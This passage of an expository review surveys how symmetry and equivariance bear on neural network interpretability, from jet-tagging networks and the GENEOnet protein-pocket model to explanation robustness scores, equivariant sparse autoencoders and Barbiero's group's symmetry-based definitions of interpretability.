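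The first column shows the opposite pattern, because IRC safety alone does not change it. The equivariant networks concentrate slightly more of their variation in a few directions, although the abstract describes the constrained networks as distributing it across several. A more compact representation gives a reader fewer directions to study, but the difference of six percentage points may not come from symmetry. The equivariant networks also have about 430,000 weights instead of 230,000 and use a different kind of layer. The experiment did not include a network with symmetry but without IRC safety, so it cannot show what symmetry does alone.

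The choice of known quantities is also a problem, because they meet the same conditions that the E(2) network was built to satisfy. Energy flow polynomials are all IRC-safe, and they depend only on the distances between particles, so rotating or shifting the map does not change them. Konar and colleagues expected the polynomials to fit the E(2) network best and the unsafe network worst. A good match is therefore partly a check that the constraints worked, and weaker evidence about whether the network is easier for a person to understand.

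Even the best match does not give a short description. In the E(2) network, the largest coefficient for the first component makes up less than 5% of the total size of all its coefficients, and the top five together make up about 11%. The polynomials also overlap, so different sets of coefficients can describe the same component almost equally well. In all four networks, the largest contributions came from polynomials that link many particles in a chain. Konar and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks learned real physics, but the same pattern appears in the unconstrained network.

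The constraints had a clearer effect on stability. On ordinary jets, the AUC varied very little between training runs, and it varied least for the unconstrained network. But when the researchers added a particle with 1% of the jet's momentum, the AUC varied most for the unconstrained network and hardly at all for the E(2) network. With a particle carrying 10% of the momentum, the unconstrained network did little better than guessing.

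Both constraints contributed to the stability. The three IRC-safe networks were all more stable than the unconstrained one, and E(2) was the most stable of the three. If the extra particle lies outside the jet, the jet recoils and its centre moves on the map, which is close to a shift that the E(2) network ignores. Stability helps with interpretation because a reading from one training run is more likely to apply to another. But the researchers measured the stability of the outputs, and two networks can produce the same output through different internal computations.

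### Seventeen numbers for protein pockets

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on the surface of a protein. GENEOnet is a small model that finds such pockets. Bocchi, Frosini and colleagues (*GENEOnet*, 2022) built it from group equivariant non-expansive operators (GENEOs), which Bergomi and colleagues had proposed as building blocks for neural networks.

A GENEO F turns one function, such as an image or a map of electric charge, into another. It is equivariant. It is also non-expansive, which means that the distance between F(x) and F(y) is never greater than the distance between x and y. The distance between two functions is the largest difference between their values at any point.

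The layer on the ring of four values, which computed three times one value plus the next, is equivariant but fails the second condition, because raising one input by 1 raises one output by 3. Dividing all the weights by 4 makes the layer a GENEO, because each output is then a weighted average of the inputs and cannot change by more than the largest change in an input.

GENEOnet divides the space around a protein into small cubes and calculates eight properties for each. A separate filter processes each property. All the filters are the same in every direction, so rotating the protein rotates the result, apart from errors due to the grid. Each filter has a single trained number. For six properties, the filter is a bell-shaped average, and the number sets its width. The filter for electric charge detects changes in charge, and its number also sets a width. The filter for distance detects an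 empty ball surrounded by atoms, and its number is the ball's radius.

The model then takes a weighted average of the eight results, with one trained weight for each. If the average exceeds a trained threshold, the model labels the cube as part of a pocket. The model has 17 numbers in total, made up of eight sizes, eight weights and one threshold. The table gives the weights that Bocchi and colleagues obtained.

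| Property | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Distance to the surface of the nearest atom | 0.362 |
| Lipophilic | Nearby atoms that repel water | 0.338 |
| Polar | Nearby polar atoms | 0.185 |
| Hydrogen-bond acceptor | Nearby atoms that can accept a hydrogen bond | 0.056 |
| Electrostatic | Nearby electric charge | 0.054 |
| Gravitational | Nearby atomic mass | 0.002 |
| Hydrophilic | Nearby atoms that attract water | 0.001 |
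| Hydrogen-bond donor | Nearby atoms that can donate a hydrogen bond | 0.001 |

Bocchi and colleagues conclude that shape and water-repelling atoms matter most, and that electric charge has little effect. The threshold for counting a cube as part of a pocket is 0.756. If each filter's result runs from 0 to 1, the other seven can contribute at most 0.638 when the distance result is 0, and the maximum without the lipophilic result is 0.662. Both totals are below the threshold, so a cube needs some support from both properties. Without the polar result, the maximum is 0.815, so that property is helpful but not essential.

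The weights can also differ from what the designers expected. Their starting rule was that a pocket must be able to both accept and donate hydrogen bonds, yet the weight for donors is almost zero. Donors may still matter, since polar atoms often form hydrogen bonds and the polar property may already supply the same information.

To test the model, Bocchi and colleagues took about 12,300 proteins, each with one known pocket. They trained 200 versions of GENEOnet, each on a random sample of 200 proteins, and used a separate set to choose the best version. They then compared that version with six other tools on the remaining three-quarters of the proteins. The table shows how often the known pocket was a tool's first choice or among its first three.

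| Tool | First choice | First three |
|---|---|---|
| GENEOnet | 79.2% | 94.1% |
| P2Rank | 72.8% | 89.1% |
| DeepPocket | 65.3% | 86.0% |
| CAVIAR | 62.0% | 77.9% |
| SiteMap | 47.5% | 54.9% |
| Fpocket | 33.2% | 53.5% |
| CavVis | 22.3% | 48.2% |

DeepPocket uses a convolutional network with 665,122 trained parameters, so the result shows that a readable model can compete on this task. But the comparison has weaknesses. The tools define pockets differently, and GENEOnet was trained on the definition used in the test, the space the bound molecule occupies. SiteMap gave no result for about 40% of the proteins, and the researchers counted these as failures. Three of the researchers work for Dompé, the drug company that funded the project and owns the code.

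None of the rivals is an unconstrained version of GENEOnet, with the same eight properties but ordinary filters. Each filter is a 17 by 17 by 17 cube of numbers, so training every entry separately would mean training 4,913 numbers per filter, whereas GENEOnet trains one. Symmetry explains only part of this reduction, because a filter that is the same in every direction can still have any value at each distance from its centre. The designers also chose a particular shape, such as a bell curve, and left only its size to be trained.

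The eight weights would also be readable without the symmetry. A filter stretched in one direction would make the model respond differently when the protein turned, but its weight would still measure how much the model relies on, say, nearby water-repelling atoms. GENEOnet is easy to read mainly because experts chose eight properties with familiar names and gave each its own weight. The symmetry visibly helps with a protein made of four identical units, where the model finds the same pocket in each unit and gives all four high scores.

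Bocchi and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on knowledge of the problem, and that ordinary machine learning is surely more effective when that knowledge is missing. People can also read an equivariant surrogate model instead of the network it imitates, but how well it explains the network depends on how closely it imitates it.

### Formulas from networks that compare examples

In physics, an invariant such as the energy of a moving object often has a short formula. In *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, Patel and Wetzel (2025) trained networks to recognise equivalent inputs and then recovered such formulas from the networks.

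They used Siamese networks, which apply the same network to several inputs and compare the results. Each training example contains three inputs. The first two are equivalent, such as two moments in the motion of the same object, and the third comes from a different object. The network is trained to give the first two similar values and the third a different one. It is an ordinary fully connected network, so the constraint is soft and learned from examples.

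If training succeeds, the network's value stays the same along the object's path, as the object's energy does. But the value may be a complicated function of the energy, such as its cube, so Patel and Wetzel compare gradients rather than look directly for a formula that matches the value. A gradient is an arrow that shows which change in the inputs would increase a quantity fastest.

For an object on a spring, with position x and speed v in suitable units, x² + v² is constant. At x = 3 and v = 4, its value is 25 and its gradient is (6, 8). The gradient of its cube is 1,875 times as long but points in the same direction. The same is true of the direction of the gradient for any smooth function that always increases with x² + v². A computer search can therefore look for a short formula whose gradients point the same way as the network's, without knowing how the network has distorted the quantity.

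Patel and Wetzel tried this in 12 experiments and recovered the right formula in all of them, apart from differences in scale or sign and small errors in some of the numbers. Some networks had learned the energy of objects under four forces, angular momentum, and the interval between events in relativity. Others had learned properties of matrices, such as the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. In one experiment, the correct energy formula contained 2 exp(x + 1) after rescaling, and the search returned exp(x + 1.684). Multiplying by 2 is the same as adding about 0.693 to the exponent, so the correct term is about exp(x + 1.693).

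Of these cases, this one gives the most complete reading, because the formula describes everything the network learned about which inputs are equivalent. But Patel and Wetzel already knew the answers. The search produces a list of formulas that trade simplicity against accuracy, and they picked the one closest to the known answer. They note that this formula was often the one at which the error fell most sharply, which would give a researcher some guidance on a new problem.

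The results also depended on the training data. In some experiments, the network learned only a polynomial approximation to the right formula, and the researchers corrected this by sampling the inputs from a wider range. Someone looking for an unknown law might not have noticed the problem.

Invariance does not determine which formula the network will learn, either. Rewriting a matrix in different coordinates leaves its trace, its determinant, and any combination of the two unchanged. The networks tended to learn the trace. To make one learn the determinant, Patel and Wetzel had to use examples in which all three matrices had the same trace.

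The researchers did not run a control without the equivalence training, so the experiments do not show how much that training contributed. The search is a post-hoc method that can in principle be applied to any single unit, including one in an unconstrained network. The equivalence training gave the search a quantity with a short formula to find, and the researchers made the search easier by using at most 16 inputs with known meanings and a single output. A network that recognises the same cat from different angles also learns to treat some inputs as equivalent, but there may be no short formula for "cat" in terms of pixels.

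## How should the tools for reading networks handle symmetry?

A tool for studying a trained network can mislead researchers if it ignores the network's symmetries. One common tool maps the network's activations so that similar inputs should lie close together. Another marks the parts of an image that affected the answer. Either can treat an image and its rotated copy as unrelated, even when the network gives both the same answer. Some researchers therefore build the symmetry constraint into the tool rather than the network, which may have no built-in rotation symmetry.

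### Equivalent inputs can lie far apart

The four-pixel image, read clockwise, is the list 9, 2, 3, 1. The simplest equivariant layer passes the list on unchanged, so a quarter-turn of the image gives the activations 1, 9, 2, 3. The distance between the two lists (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) is about 10.9. A grey image with activations 4, 4, 4, 4 is about 6.2 from the original. A map based on these distances would place the image closer to a grey square than to its own rotated copy.

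Hansen, Calissano and Feragen (2024), in *Interpreting Equivariant Representations*, explain how this misleads people. An equivariant network has a different set of activations for each version of an input, and the version a researcher sees usually depends on how the data were collected. A meaningful comparison has to involve each input's whole orbit, the set of all its versions. The quotient distance between two inputs is the smallest distance between a version of one and a version of the other. It is 0 for the image and its rotated copy, and still 6.2 for the grey image, which rotation does not change.

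Many statistical methods need ordinary coordinates, and orbits are often hard to express in them. Hansen and colleagues therefore use an invariant projection, a function that turns a representation into new coordinates that are the same for every version of the input. They choose it after training, so it does not restrict the network. A poor choice, such as sending everything to zero, loses information. Ideally, the projection would preserve every quotient distance, but for some groups no such projection exists.

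When the group contains every possible reordering of a list, sorting is ideal because it brings two lists as close together as any reordering can. The lists (1, 5) and (7, 2) are about 6.7 apart, and sorting them into (1, 5) and (2, 7) reduces the distance to about 2.2. Pairing the smaller number in each list with the larger number in the other increases the squared distance by twice the product of the two lists' gaps. Here the gaps are 4 and 5, so the squared distance rises by 40, from 5 to 45. Longer lists can be sorted by repeatedly swapping two numbers that are out of order, and none of these swaps increases the distance.

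Sorting would not suit the four-pixel image, because it gives the same result for 9, 2, 3, 1 and 9, 3, 2, 1, even though no number of quarter-turns changes one image into the other.

### Maps of molecules and digits

Hansen and colleagues tested sorting on the roughly 130,000 molecules of QM9. They trained a variational autoencoder that stores each molecule as a short list of numbers, one for each non-hydrogen atom. Listing the atoms in a different order reorders the numbers in the same way. Before analysing the lists, they shuffled the atoms to remove any order that came from the dataset.

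They then drew two-dimensional maps of the molecules, using the same network for each map. On the map made from the unsorted lists, molecules with similar chemical properties were scattered, as if the network had learned nothing about those properties. On the map made from the sorted lists, the properties followed a clear pattern.

Symmetry also affects interpolation, in which researchers move in a straight line between two representations and decode the points along the way. The lists (1, 5) and (5, 1) contain the same numbers in a different order, but their midpoint is (3, 3). So a line from a molecule to a reordered copy of itself can pass through different molecules. If two lists are sorted, every list on the line between them is sorted too. Hansen and colleagues compared 10,000 interpolations and found that neighbouring molecules along the line differed less when the lists were sorted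 first.

They also predicted each molecule's properties from those of its nearest neighbours. The sorted lists gave consistently lower errors than the unsorted ones, and did better than the usual ways of pooling a list into an invariant summary, which lose information that sorting keeps.

Sorting had no equivalent for a digit classifier with built-in rotation symmetry, so Hansen and colleagues projected its activations using random matrices, restricted so that rotation would not change the results. By Schur's lemma, such a matrix can use only the parts of the representation that stay fixed under rotation. On the ring of four values, it could use only the sum, and so could not tell 9, 2, 3, 1 from 4, 4, 4, 3. The projection retained much more information from the digit classifier, which has many fixed activations. The classes were hard to tell apart on a map of the original activations but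 separated clearly after projection, and a nearest-neighbour classifier also became more accurate. The projection cannot generally be reversed, which rules out interpolation.

Avoiding equivariant networks doesn't avoid the problem, because an ordinary convolutional network trained on rotated digits had it too. When Hansen and colleagues mapped that network's activations, the classes were mixed together for randomly rotated digits but separate for upright ones. The researchers acknowledge that it may be unclear which projection to use for a given architecture.

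### Explanations that should move with the input

*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) applies the same reasoning to explanations of individual answers. If a network gives exactly the same answer when an image shifts, a faithful explanation should point to the same evidence. A saliency map should shift with the image, while a list of the concepts in the image should stay the same.

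They measure this with two scores. Let e(x) be the explanation for input x, and let s be the similarity of two explanations, which is the cosine similarity for numerical explanations and the share of matching entries for lists of categories. The invariance score is the average of s(e(gx), e(x)) over all transformations g in the group. The equivariance score is the average of s(e(gx), g e(x)), and a perfect value for either score is 1.

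For example, suppose a faulty saliency method always marks the top-left pixel of the four-pixel image. Its map is 1, 0, 0, 0 however the image is turned, so its invariance score is 1. But a saliency map should be equivariant, so the map of the turned image should match the original map turned by the same angle. The two maps match at zero degrees, where the similarity is 1. At the other three angles, the turned map has its mark in a different corner and the similarity is 0. The equivariance score is the average, 0.25.

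Crabbé and van der Schaar proved which methods are sure to pass when the network is exactly invariant.

| Method | What it produces | Correct behaviour | Condition for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Map of the parts of the input that matter | Equivariant | Invariant baseline, and transformations that only rearrange the input |
| Example importance, using the loss | Scores for training examples | Invariant | None |
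| Example importance, using activations | Scores for training examples | Invariant | Activations from an invariant layer |
| Concept-based | Concepts present in the input | Invariant | Activations from an invariant layer |

A feature importance method replaces the parts of the input it removes with a baseline. An entirely black image is an invariant baseline because rotating it changes nothing, but a random image usually isn't invariant.

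The experimental results matched the proofs on five types of data: heart recordings shifted in time, molecules with reordered atoms, sets of points in space, film reviews treated as unordered words, and shifted pictures of clothing. Gradient Shap and Feature Permutation, two feature importance methods with random baselines, did not reliably give equivariant maps. The methods based on the loss always passed. Those based on activations, including the concept methods, passed on invariant layers but not on equivariant ones. This is a serious limitation because most designers keep the inner layers equivariant, and those are often the layers researchers want to understand.

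If an explanation should be invariant but isn't, researchers can repair it by running the method on every version of the input that the symmetry group produces and averaging the results. Starting from a different version only changes the order of the terms, so the average is exactly invariant. If a concept detector gives 1, 1, 0 and 1 for the four rotations of an image, the repaired detector gives 0.75 for all of them. For large groups, averaging over a random sample of transformations gives approximate invariance. In tests on the heart recordings and clothing pictures, the score rose steadily as the sample grew, faster for some concept methods than for others.

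The same average would obscure which pixel matters in a saliency map. If a correct map marks one pixel and rotates with the image, averaging its four versions marks all four of that pixel's positions equally. The researcher would have to rotate each map back to the original orientation before averaging.

An explanation can also get a perfect score and still be wrong. For example, a method that marks every pixel equally for every image passes both tests but explains nothing. The scores can reveal a bad explanation of an exactly invariant network, but showing that an explanation is good requires other evidence.

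### When the network is only roughly symmetric

The scores are harder to interpret for networks that are only approximately invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested two image classifiers designed to favour, but not guarantee, invariance to rotations and reflections. The predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training, but the gradients, on which many saliency maps depend, lost their equivariance.

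A small error in the output can come with a large error in the gradient. Adding 0.01 sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by 10. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore warn that a method that works for an exactly invariant network may fail for a nearly invariant one.

The explanation may also correctly reflect an inconsistency in the network. Moskalev and colleagues' saliency maps suggested this in their augmented network, which seemed to rely on different parts of a digit as the digit rotated. Averaging the explanations would hide the inconsistency. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore recommend enforcing invariance only when the network itself is invariant.

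Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, object that repairing the explanation leaves the network itself inconsistent, so they change the network. For each training image, they search for a small set of regions that is enough to support the network's answer. They then transform the image, for example by flipping it, and train the network to rely on the corresponding regions. On photographs in 100 classes, this raised the stability score of a vision transformer's explanations from 0.14 to 0.27 and reduced the model's accuracy by 0.28 percentage points.

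They avoid training on the usual gradient-based maps because a network could learn to produce consistent maps while still relying on inconsistent evidence. Instead, they make maps by removing or keeping regions and measuring the effect on the answer, which ties the maps more closely to what the network uses.

*DAVE* (2026) filters a vision transformer's saliency map without changing the network. It keeps the part of the map that moves consistently when the image changes slightly, to remove patterns that come from the architecture rather than the individual image. The filter could also remove real evidence if the network relies on different features after a small rotation.

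### Two equally good explanations

Even a perfectly equivariant explanation can cause problems when the input is symmetric. Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, studied networks that predict whether a molecule causes mutations. Some molecules have two nitro groups that can be swapped without changing the molecule, so an equivariant method must give both groups equal scores.

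However, researchers usually report only a fixed number of the highest-scoring bonds. If two bonds both score 0.8 and only one place is left, the software typically picks whichever comes first in its list. Xu and colleagues examined 25 molecules with interchangeable nitro groups, reporting ten bonds for each. For six of them, an equivariant method called Integrated Gradients gave both groups the same score, but the report included only one. In each case, the network gave the same output for a report that included the other group instead. With so few molecules, the true rate of such omissions could plausibly be between about 12% and 43%.

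Such symmetry is common in molecules. Of the 4,337 molecules in the larger collection used in well-known papers on explaining these networks, 93.4% have at least one symmetry. Xu and colleagues proved that a single explanation cannot always be both symmetric and as short as possible. For instance, if a molecule has two symmetric nitro groups and either alone is enough to support the answer, reporting only one breaks the symmetry, while reporting both makes the explanation longer than necessary.

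They recommend reporting complete orbits, so that interchangeable bonds appear together or not at all. This added an average of 0.43 bonds to each report. They also warn against using repeatability to judge quality. Always choosing the first bond in the list scored a perfect 1 for agreement between runs, while choosing at random among equivalent bonds scored 0.80, although both are equally arbitrary.

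The relevant symmetries are those of the data the network receives. A network that does not receive chemical bond types cannot distinguish some atoms that chemists can. When bond types were provided, a new network separated 99.7% of these pairs of atoms on one dataset but only 13.9% on another, apparently because bond types were less useful for that task.

### Features with a version for each rotation

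Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have trouble with symmetry too. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which is that each feature has a direction in activation space and an input's activations are a weighted sum of its features' directions. The hypothesis doesn't specify how the directions for a shape and its rotated copy are related.

Suppose a network represents a shape as (3, 0) when it is upright, and as (0, 3), (−3, 0) and (0, −3) after one, two and three quarter-turns. An SAE whose features cannot be negative needs four features to represent this exactly, and nothing in the SAE indicates that the four are related.

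Gorton's group crosscoder, which found the feature families in InceptionV1, keeps each family together by giving each feature one block of numbers per transformation. In the example, one feature would have the blocks (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), one for each quarter-turn.

The crosscoder computes its features from the original image alone, so researchers can visualise them just as they would an ordinary SAE's. But its decoder predicts the activations for every version of the image, so it grows with the number of transformations in the group. With 100 activations, 1,000 features and 32 transformations, the decoder has 3.2 million weights, compared with 100,000 in an ordinary SAE's decoder.

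Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the separate blocks with a rule that extends the linear representation hypothesis. They assume that the activations for an input in some reference orientation are a weighted sum of feature directions. Turning the input multiplies that sum by a matrix that depends on the size of the turn. For quarter-turns, a single matrix M is enough, since a half-turn applies it twice. In the example, the direction (1, 0) and a 90-degree rotation matrix account for all four versions. With 100 activations, M adds only 10,000 weights, even if the group contains many small turns.

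Their equivariant SAE has an encoder that should give the same features for every version of an input. The decoder turns these features into activations for the reference orientation, and M converts them to the actual orientation. The researchers tried three ways of encouraging invariance during training. One makes every version reconstruct the reference activations, another penalises differences between the features, and a third penalises differences between the decoder's outputs. These are soft constraints, and M is learned from examples, so the tool still depends on the choice of data.

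This works only if a matrix accurately describes how the activations change. The table shows how much of the activations' variation M explained for quarter-turns, compared with assuming that the activations do not change. None of these networks has rotation symmetry built in.

| Network | Images | Using M | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder | Simple shapes | 99.3% | 17.6% |
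| Fully connected autoencoder | Simple shapes | 99.8% | 66.8% |
| Vision transformer | Simple shapes | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Galaxy network | Galaxies | 94.2% | 90.8% |
| Blood cell network | Blood cells | 88.3% | 77.7% |

M explained more than 97% of the variation on the shapes, including when the researchers added reflections. This result is most impressive for the convolutional autoencoder, because the vision transformer's activations barely changed under rotation and left little for M to explain.

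### Are the features more useful?

Erdogan and Lucic first tested equivariant SAEs on artificial 16-dimensional activations, made from 8 to 32 known features that each came in several transformed versions. The equivariant SAEs recovered the true features better than ordinary ones but reconstructed the activations less accurately. They also needed far fewer weights than the group crosscoder or wider ordinary SAEs.

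Recovery was still imperfect. In a test with randomly chosen reference versions, the learned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.73 to 0.88 with the true ones. Detecting a true feature from a single learned one also became harder with more features. The average F1 score was 0.61 to 0.68 with 8 features and 0.29 to 0.45 with 32. The F1 score is 1 if a detector finds every positive example without false alarms, and close to 0 if it finds almost none.

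The next test used pictures with one of eight shapes in each quarter. The researchers trained classifiers to answer 180 yes-or-no questions about the pictures from reconstructed activations, using only a few of each SAE's features. The table gives F1 scores for a group of four rotations and their reflections, averaged over the three networks for shapes. In these runs, each SAE could use eight features at a time. Each entry is the best result from either the four non-equivariant SAEs or the three equivariant ones.

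| Question | Number of questions | One feature, other SAEs | One feature, equivariant | 16 features, other SAEs | 16 features, equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this shape present? | 8 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Is it present in this orientation? | 28 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Is it present in this position? | 32 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Is it present in this position and orientation? | 112 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

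The equivariant SAEs did better in almost every comparison, but a wide ordinary SAE was better at finding positions with 16 features. The largest gains were on questions about orientation. Part of this advantage may come from the design of the test. An ordinary SAE has to use some of its features to represent orientation, while an equivariant one can leave that to the matrix, and using the matrix requires knowing how far the image has turned. This can't explain the gain on the first question, about which shapes are in the image, because turning the image doesn't change the answer. However, that gain almost disappears with 16 features.

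The tests on real images avoid the problem because rotating an image of a galaxy or a blood cell doesn't change its class. They used 10,000 galaxies in four classes and 41,906 blood cells of 18 types. The classifiers received only the invariant features, without M. The equivariant SAEs again gave the most accurate classifiers, but the best way of encouraging invariance depended on the dataset. Penalising differences between the features worked best for the blood cells and worst for the galaxies.

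The equivariant SAEs generally reconstructed the activations of the galaxy and blood cell networks less accurately than ordinary SAEs. On the shapes, they reconstructed the two autoencoders' activations better and the vision transformer's worse. Erdogan and Lucic conclude that reconstruction accuracy is a poor guide to whether features are useful. Ghosh and colleagues' results on language models also suggested this.

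A classifier trained directly on the network's activations often does better than one trained on an SAE's features, as Erdogan and Lucic acknowledge. On the galaxies, the equivariant SAE caught up with direct classification only as the number of features increased. Someone who just wants to predict a label may therefore not need an SAE. An SAE is more useful if people can name its features, but these experiments measured how well classifiers could use them. Erdogan and Lucic leave using M to help label the features for future work.

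## Can interpretability itself be defined by symmetries?

Every symmetry discussed so far transforms the data, for example by rotating an image or listing a molecule's atoms in a different order. A research group led by Pietro Barbiero uses the word more broadly, for agreement between a model and the person who uses it. In four papers from 2025 and 2026, the group argues that existing definitions of interpretability are too vague to test, and that designers could use conditions written as symmetries to decide what to build.

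### Two routes to one prediction

*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) calls a system interpretable to a user who can interact with it and accurately forecast its outputs. Its example is Donald Duck, who has lost the manual for his thermostat. The thermostat has a wheel with eight positions and a display from 0 to 10. When he turns the wheel to 6, the display drops to 1 and he starts to sweat. When he turns it to 4, the display shows 2 and he is comfortable. He concludes that higher positions mean more heat and that a reading of 2 means comfort.

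Donald can now predict his comfort at position 4 by two routes. He can let the thermostat run, read the 2 on its display and translate that into "comfortable". Or he can translate position 4 into "medium heat" and work out that medium heat is comfortable. Inference equivariance means that the two routes always agree. Formally, h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)) for every input x, where m is the model, h is the user's own reasoning and τ translates the model's terms into the user's.

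Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turned this test into a definition of interpretability. Under this definition, any function is interpretable in principle, because some user and some translation will make the two routes agree. Interpretability also comes in degrees. If Donald understands positions 3 to 6 but is wrong about the rest, the thermostat is partly interpretable to him.

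The definition also needs to restrict translations, because if a translation turned every input and output into the same word, the two routes would always agree and the user would learn nothing. Barbiero's group therefore requires translations to be sound, meaning that a word and its translation apply to the same objects. For example, "red" can become the Latin *rubrum*, but not *unum*, which means "one".

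### A table with too many rows

The direct way to check inference equivariance is to list every possible input in a table and compare the user's prediction with the model's output for each one. With n yes-or-no inputs, the table has 2ⁿ rows. For a 10 by 10 black-and-white image, as before, that is 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion rows per second, the check would take 40 trillion years. Checking only the training examples is quick, but the user could still mispredict the model's output on a new input.

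Both *Foundations of Interpretable Models* and *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* state that this table would have more rows than the observable universe has atoms. The usual estimate is around 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the claim is wrong, though it would be true for an image of 17 by 17 pixels. The argument does not depend on the comparison, since even 10³⁰ rows would be too many.

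The group's main remedy is to check the model's concepts instead of its raw inputs. If the output depends on the image only through ten yes-or-no concepts, the table from concepts to outputs has 1,024 rows. Barbiero and colleagues prove that a shorter check is possible if the concepts keep all the information that matters for the task and the translation is sound.

But this moves much of the difficulty to the concepts. The network still has to compute all ten for any of 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, and someone has to establish that its concept "round" matches what the user means by "round". In practice, as Barbiero and colleagues say, researchers train the model's concepts to match reference labels, which cover only a sample of the inputs.

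*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* proposes showing the user less at a time as another remedy. People can keep only about seven things in mind, so Donald couldn't understand a thermostat with 100 knobs. A thermostat with 365 knobs would be easier if only one worked each day and a light showed which. The thermostat would keep all its settings, and he would have to understand only one knob at a time. But he still couldn't predict tomorrow's knob unless he also understood what controls the light.

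### Four conditions

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, from January 2026, adds three conditions to inference equivariance. The paper's hypothesis is that a model is interpretable to a given user if it meets all four.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | The user can predict the model's outputs | Donald predicts his comfort from the wheel |
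| Information invariance | A much smaller set of variables keeps everything in the input that matters for the output | The brightness of one pixel is unnecessary for telling cats from dogs |
| Concept-closure invariance | Translating a concept's name does not change which objects it covers | "Black" can become the French *noir*, but not *un* |
| Structural invariance | The model is of a kind that the user can reason about | A user who thinks in linear terms needs a linear model |

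The last condition makes interpretability depend on the user. For example, suppose a model tends to answer yes when exactly one of two facts is true. A student who can reason only with weighted sums cannot simulate it, because no weighted sum is high when one fact is true and low when neither or both are. A researcher who can also reason with a sum whose slope changes at some point can simulate it. So the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

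These conditions rule out many approaches. A decision tree that works on individual pixels fails because pixels are not concepts. Methods that score each part of the input for its importance fail because they do not reduce the input to fewer variables. Sparse autoencoders fail because nothing restricts how the network gets from their features to an answer.

Some researchers doubt that a universal definition is possible, since what counts as interpretable depends on the user and the task. The paper addresses this with a definition that has the same form for everyone but includes the user as one of its terms. This is a fair answer, but to apply the definition in practice, someone has to describe the kinds of reasoning a particular user can do, and the paper assumes that this description is given.

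### An apple in three versions

*The Standard Interpretable Model*, which the group released in June 2026 and last revised in November, reduces the list to three premises. It turns each premise into a symmetry and each symmetry into a constraint that a computer can check. Its running example is a model that recognises apples using the concepts "round" and "size".

The first premise is that a concept means the same thing to the model as to the user. The paper requires the two to agree only on the order of objects, not on their exact scores. If enlarging an apple raises the user's score for size, it must also raise the model's score. For example, if the user's score rises from 4 to 6, a model whose score rises from 0.2 to 0.5 satisfies the symmetry, and one whose score falls from 0.5 to 0.3 violates it. The constraint requires a penalty to be zero. The penalty applies whenever the user's score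 rises and the model's does not, and it could be the size of the fall, which is 0.2 in this example.

According to the second premise, only the shared concepts may affect the output. Turning the apple upside down changes neither its size nor its roundness, so the symmetry requires the output to stay the same. Enlarging the apple may change the output, because size is one of the concepts. The output's gradient, its direction of fastest increase, must therefore be a weighted sum of the concepts' gradients.

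With one concept and one output, the violation is 1 minus the square of the cosine of the angle between their gradients. Suppose the model stores an apple's width, height and redness, and defines size as width plus height. The gradient of size is (1, 1, 0). An output with gradient (2, 2, 0) points the same way, so the violation is 0. If the output also depends on redness, with gradient (1, 1, 1), the violation is one third. If the output depends on redness alone, the violation is 1.

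The third premise restricts how the output may depend on the concepts. For a user who reasons linearly, the symmetry is a form of averaging. If an apple is enlarged by some amount and the original is shrunk by the same amount, the average of the two outputs must equal the output for the original apple. An output of three times the size satisfies this, since sizes 5 and 3 give 15 and 9, which average 12, the output for size 4. The square of the size does not, because sizes 5 and 3 give an average of 17, while size 4 gives 16. The constraint requires the second derivative to be zero, which is true only of straight lines. Users who reason differently get other transformations, such as one that permits only functions with flat steps.

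Inference equivariance is no longer on the list. The three conditions should make it easier for a user to predict the model, but none of them measures whether anyone can. *The Standard Interpretable Model* says user studies could test this but does not include one.

### A penalty or a guarantee

A designer can add the three constraints to the loss as soft constraints, or make them hard constraints by building them into the architecture, which the paper calls compiling them. As with rotations, a loss penalty acts only where the designer applies it.

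The researchers tested this on small artificial problems. For the second premise, they applied the penalty at a single point in the input space. After about 1,000 passes through the data, the network satisfied the constraint at that point about as well as one with the constraint built in. Elsewhere, the penalized network's output still depended on things the concept did not capture, while the network with the built-in constraint satisfied it everywhere.

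The test of the first premise showed that scores can be accurate but in the wrong order. An ordinary network copied the user's scores with the smallest average error but reversed the most pairs of objects. For example, if a user rates two apples 5.0 and 5.1, a model that rates them 5.1 and 5.0 is off by only 0.1 on each but reverses which one is rated larger. The penalty reduced reversals, and the architectural version made the fewest.

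The second and third constraints are straightforward to compile. Any concept bottleneck model satisfies the second. If its output is also a weighted sum of the concepts, it satisfies the linear version of the third. *The Standard Interpretable Model* acknowledges that existing methods do not compile the first constraint and that nobody knows how to do so efficiently in large models.

### Pairs of examples instead of transformations

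This is difficult because nobody knows the transformations. A quarter-turn follows an exact rule for moving pixels, but there is no general rule for making the object in a photograph rounder. *The Standard Interpretable Model* therefore uses pairs of examples. If a person says that one object is rounder than another, the paper treats the rounder object as a transformed version of the other. The meaning of the model's concepts then depends on the choice of data, a dependence that symmetry constraints were supposed to avoid.

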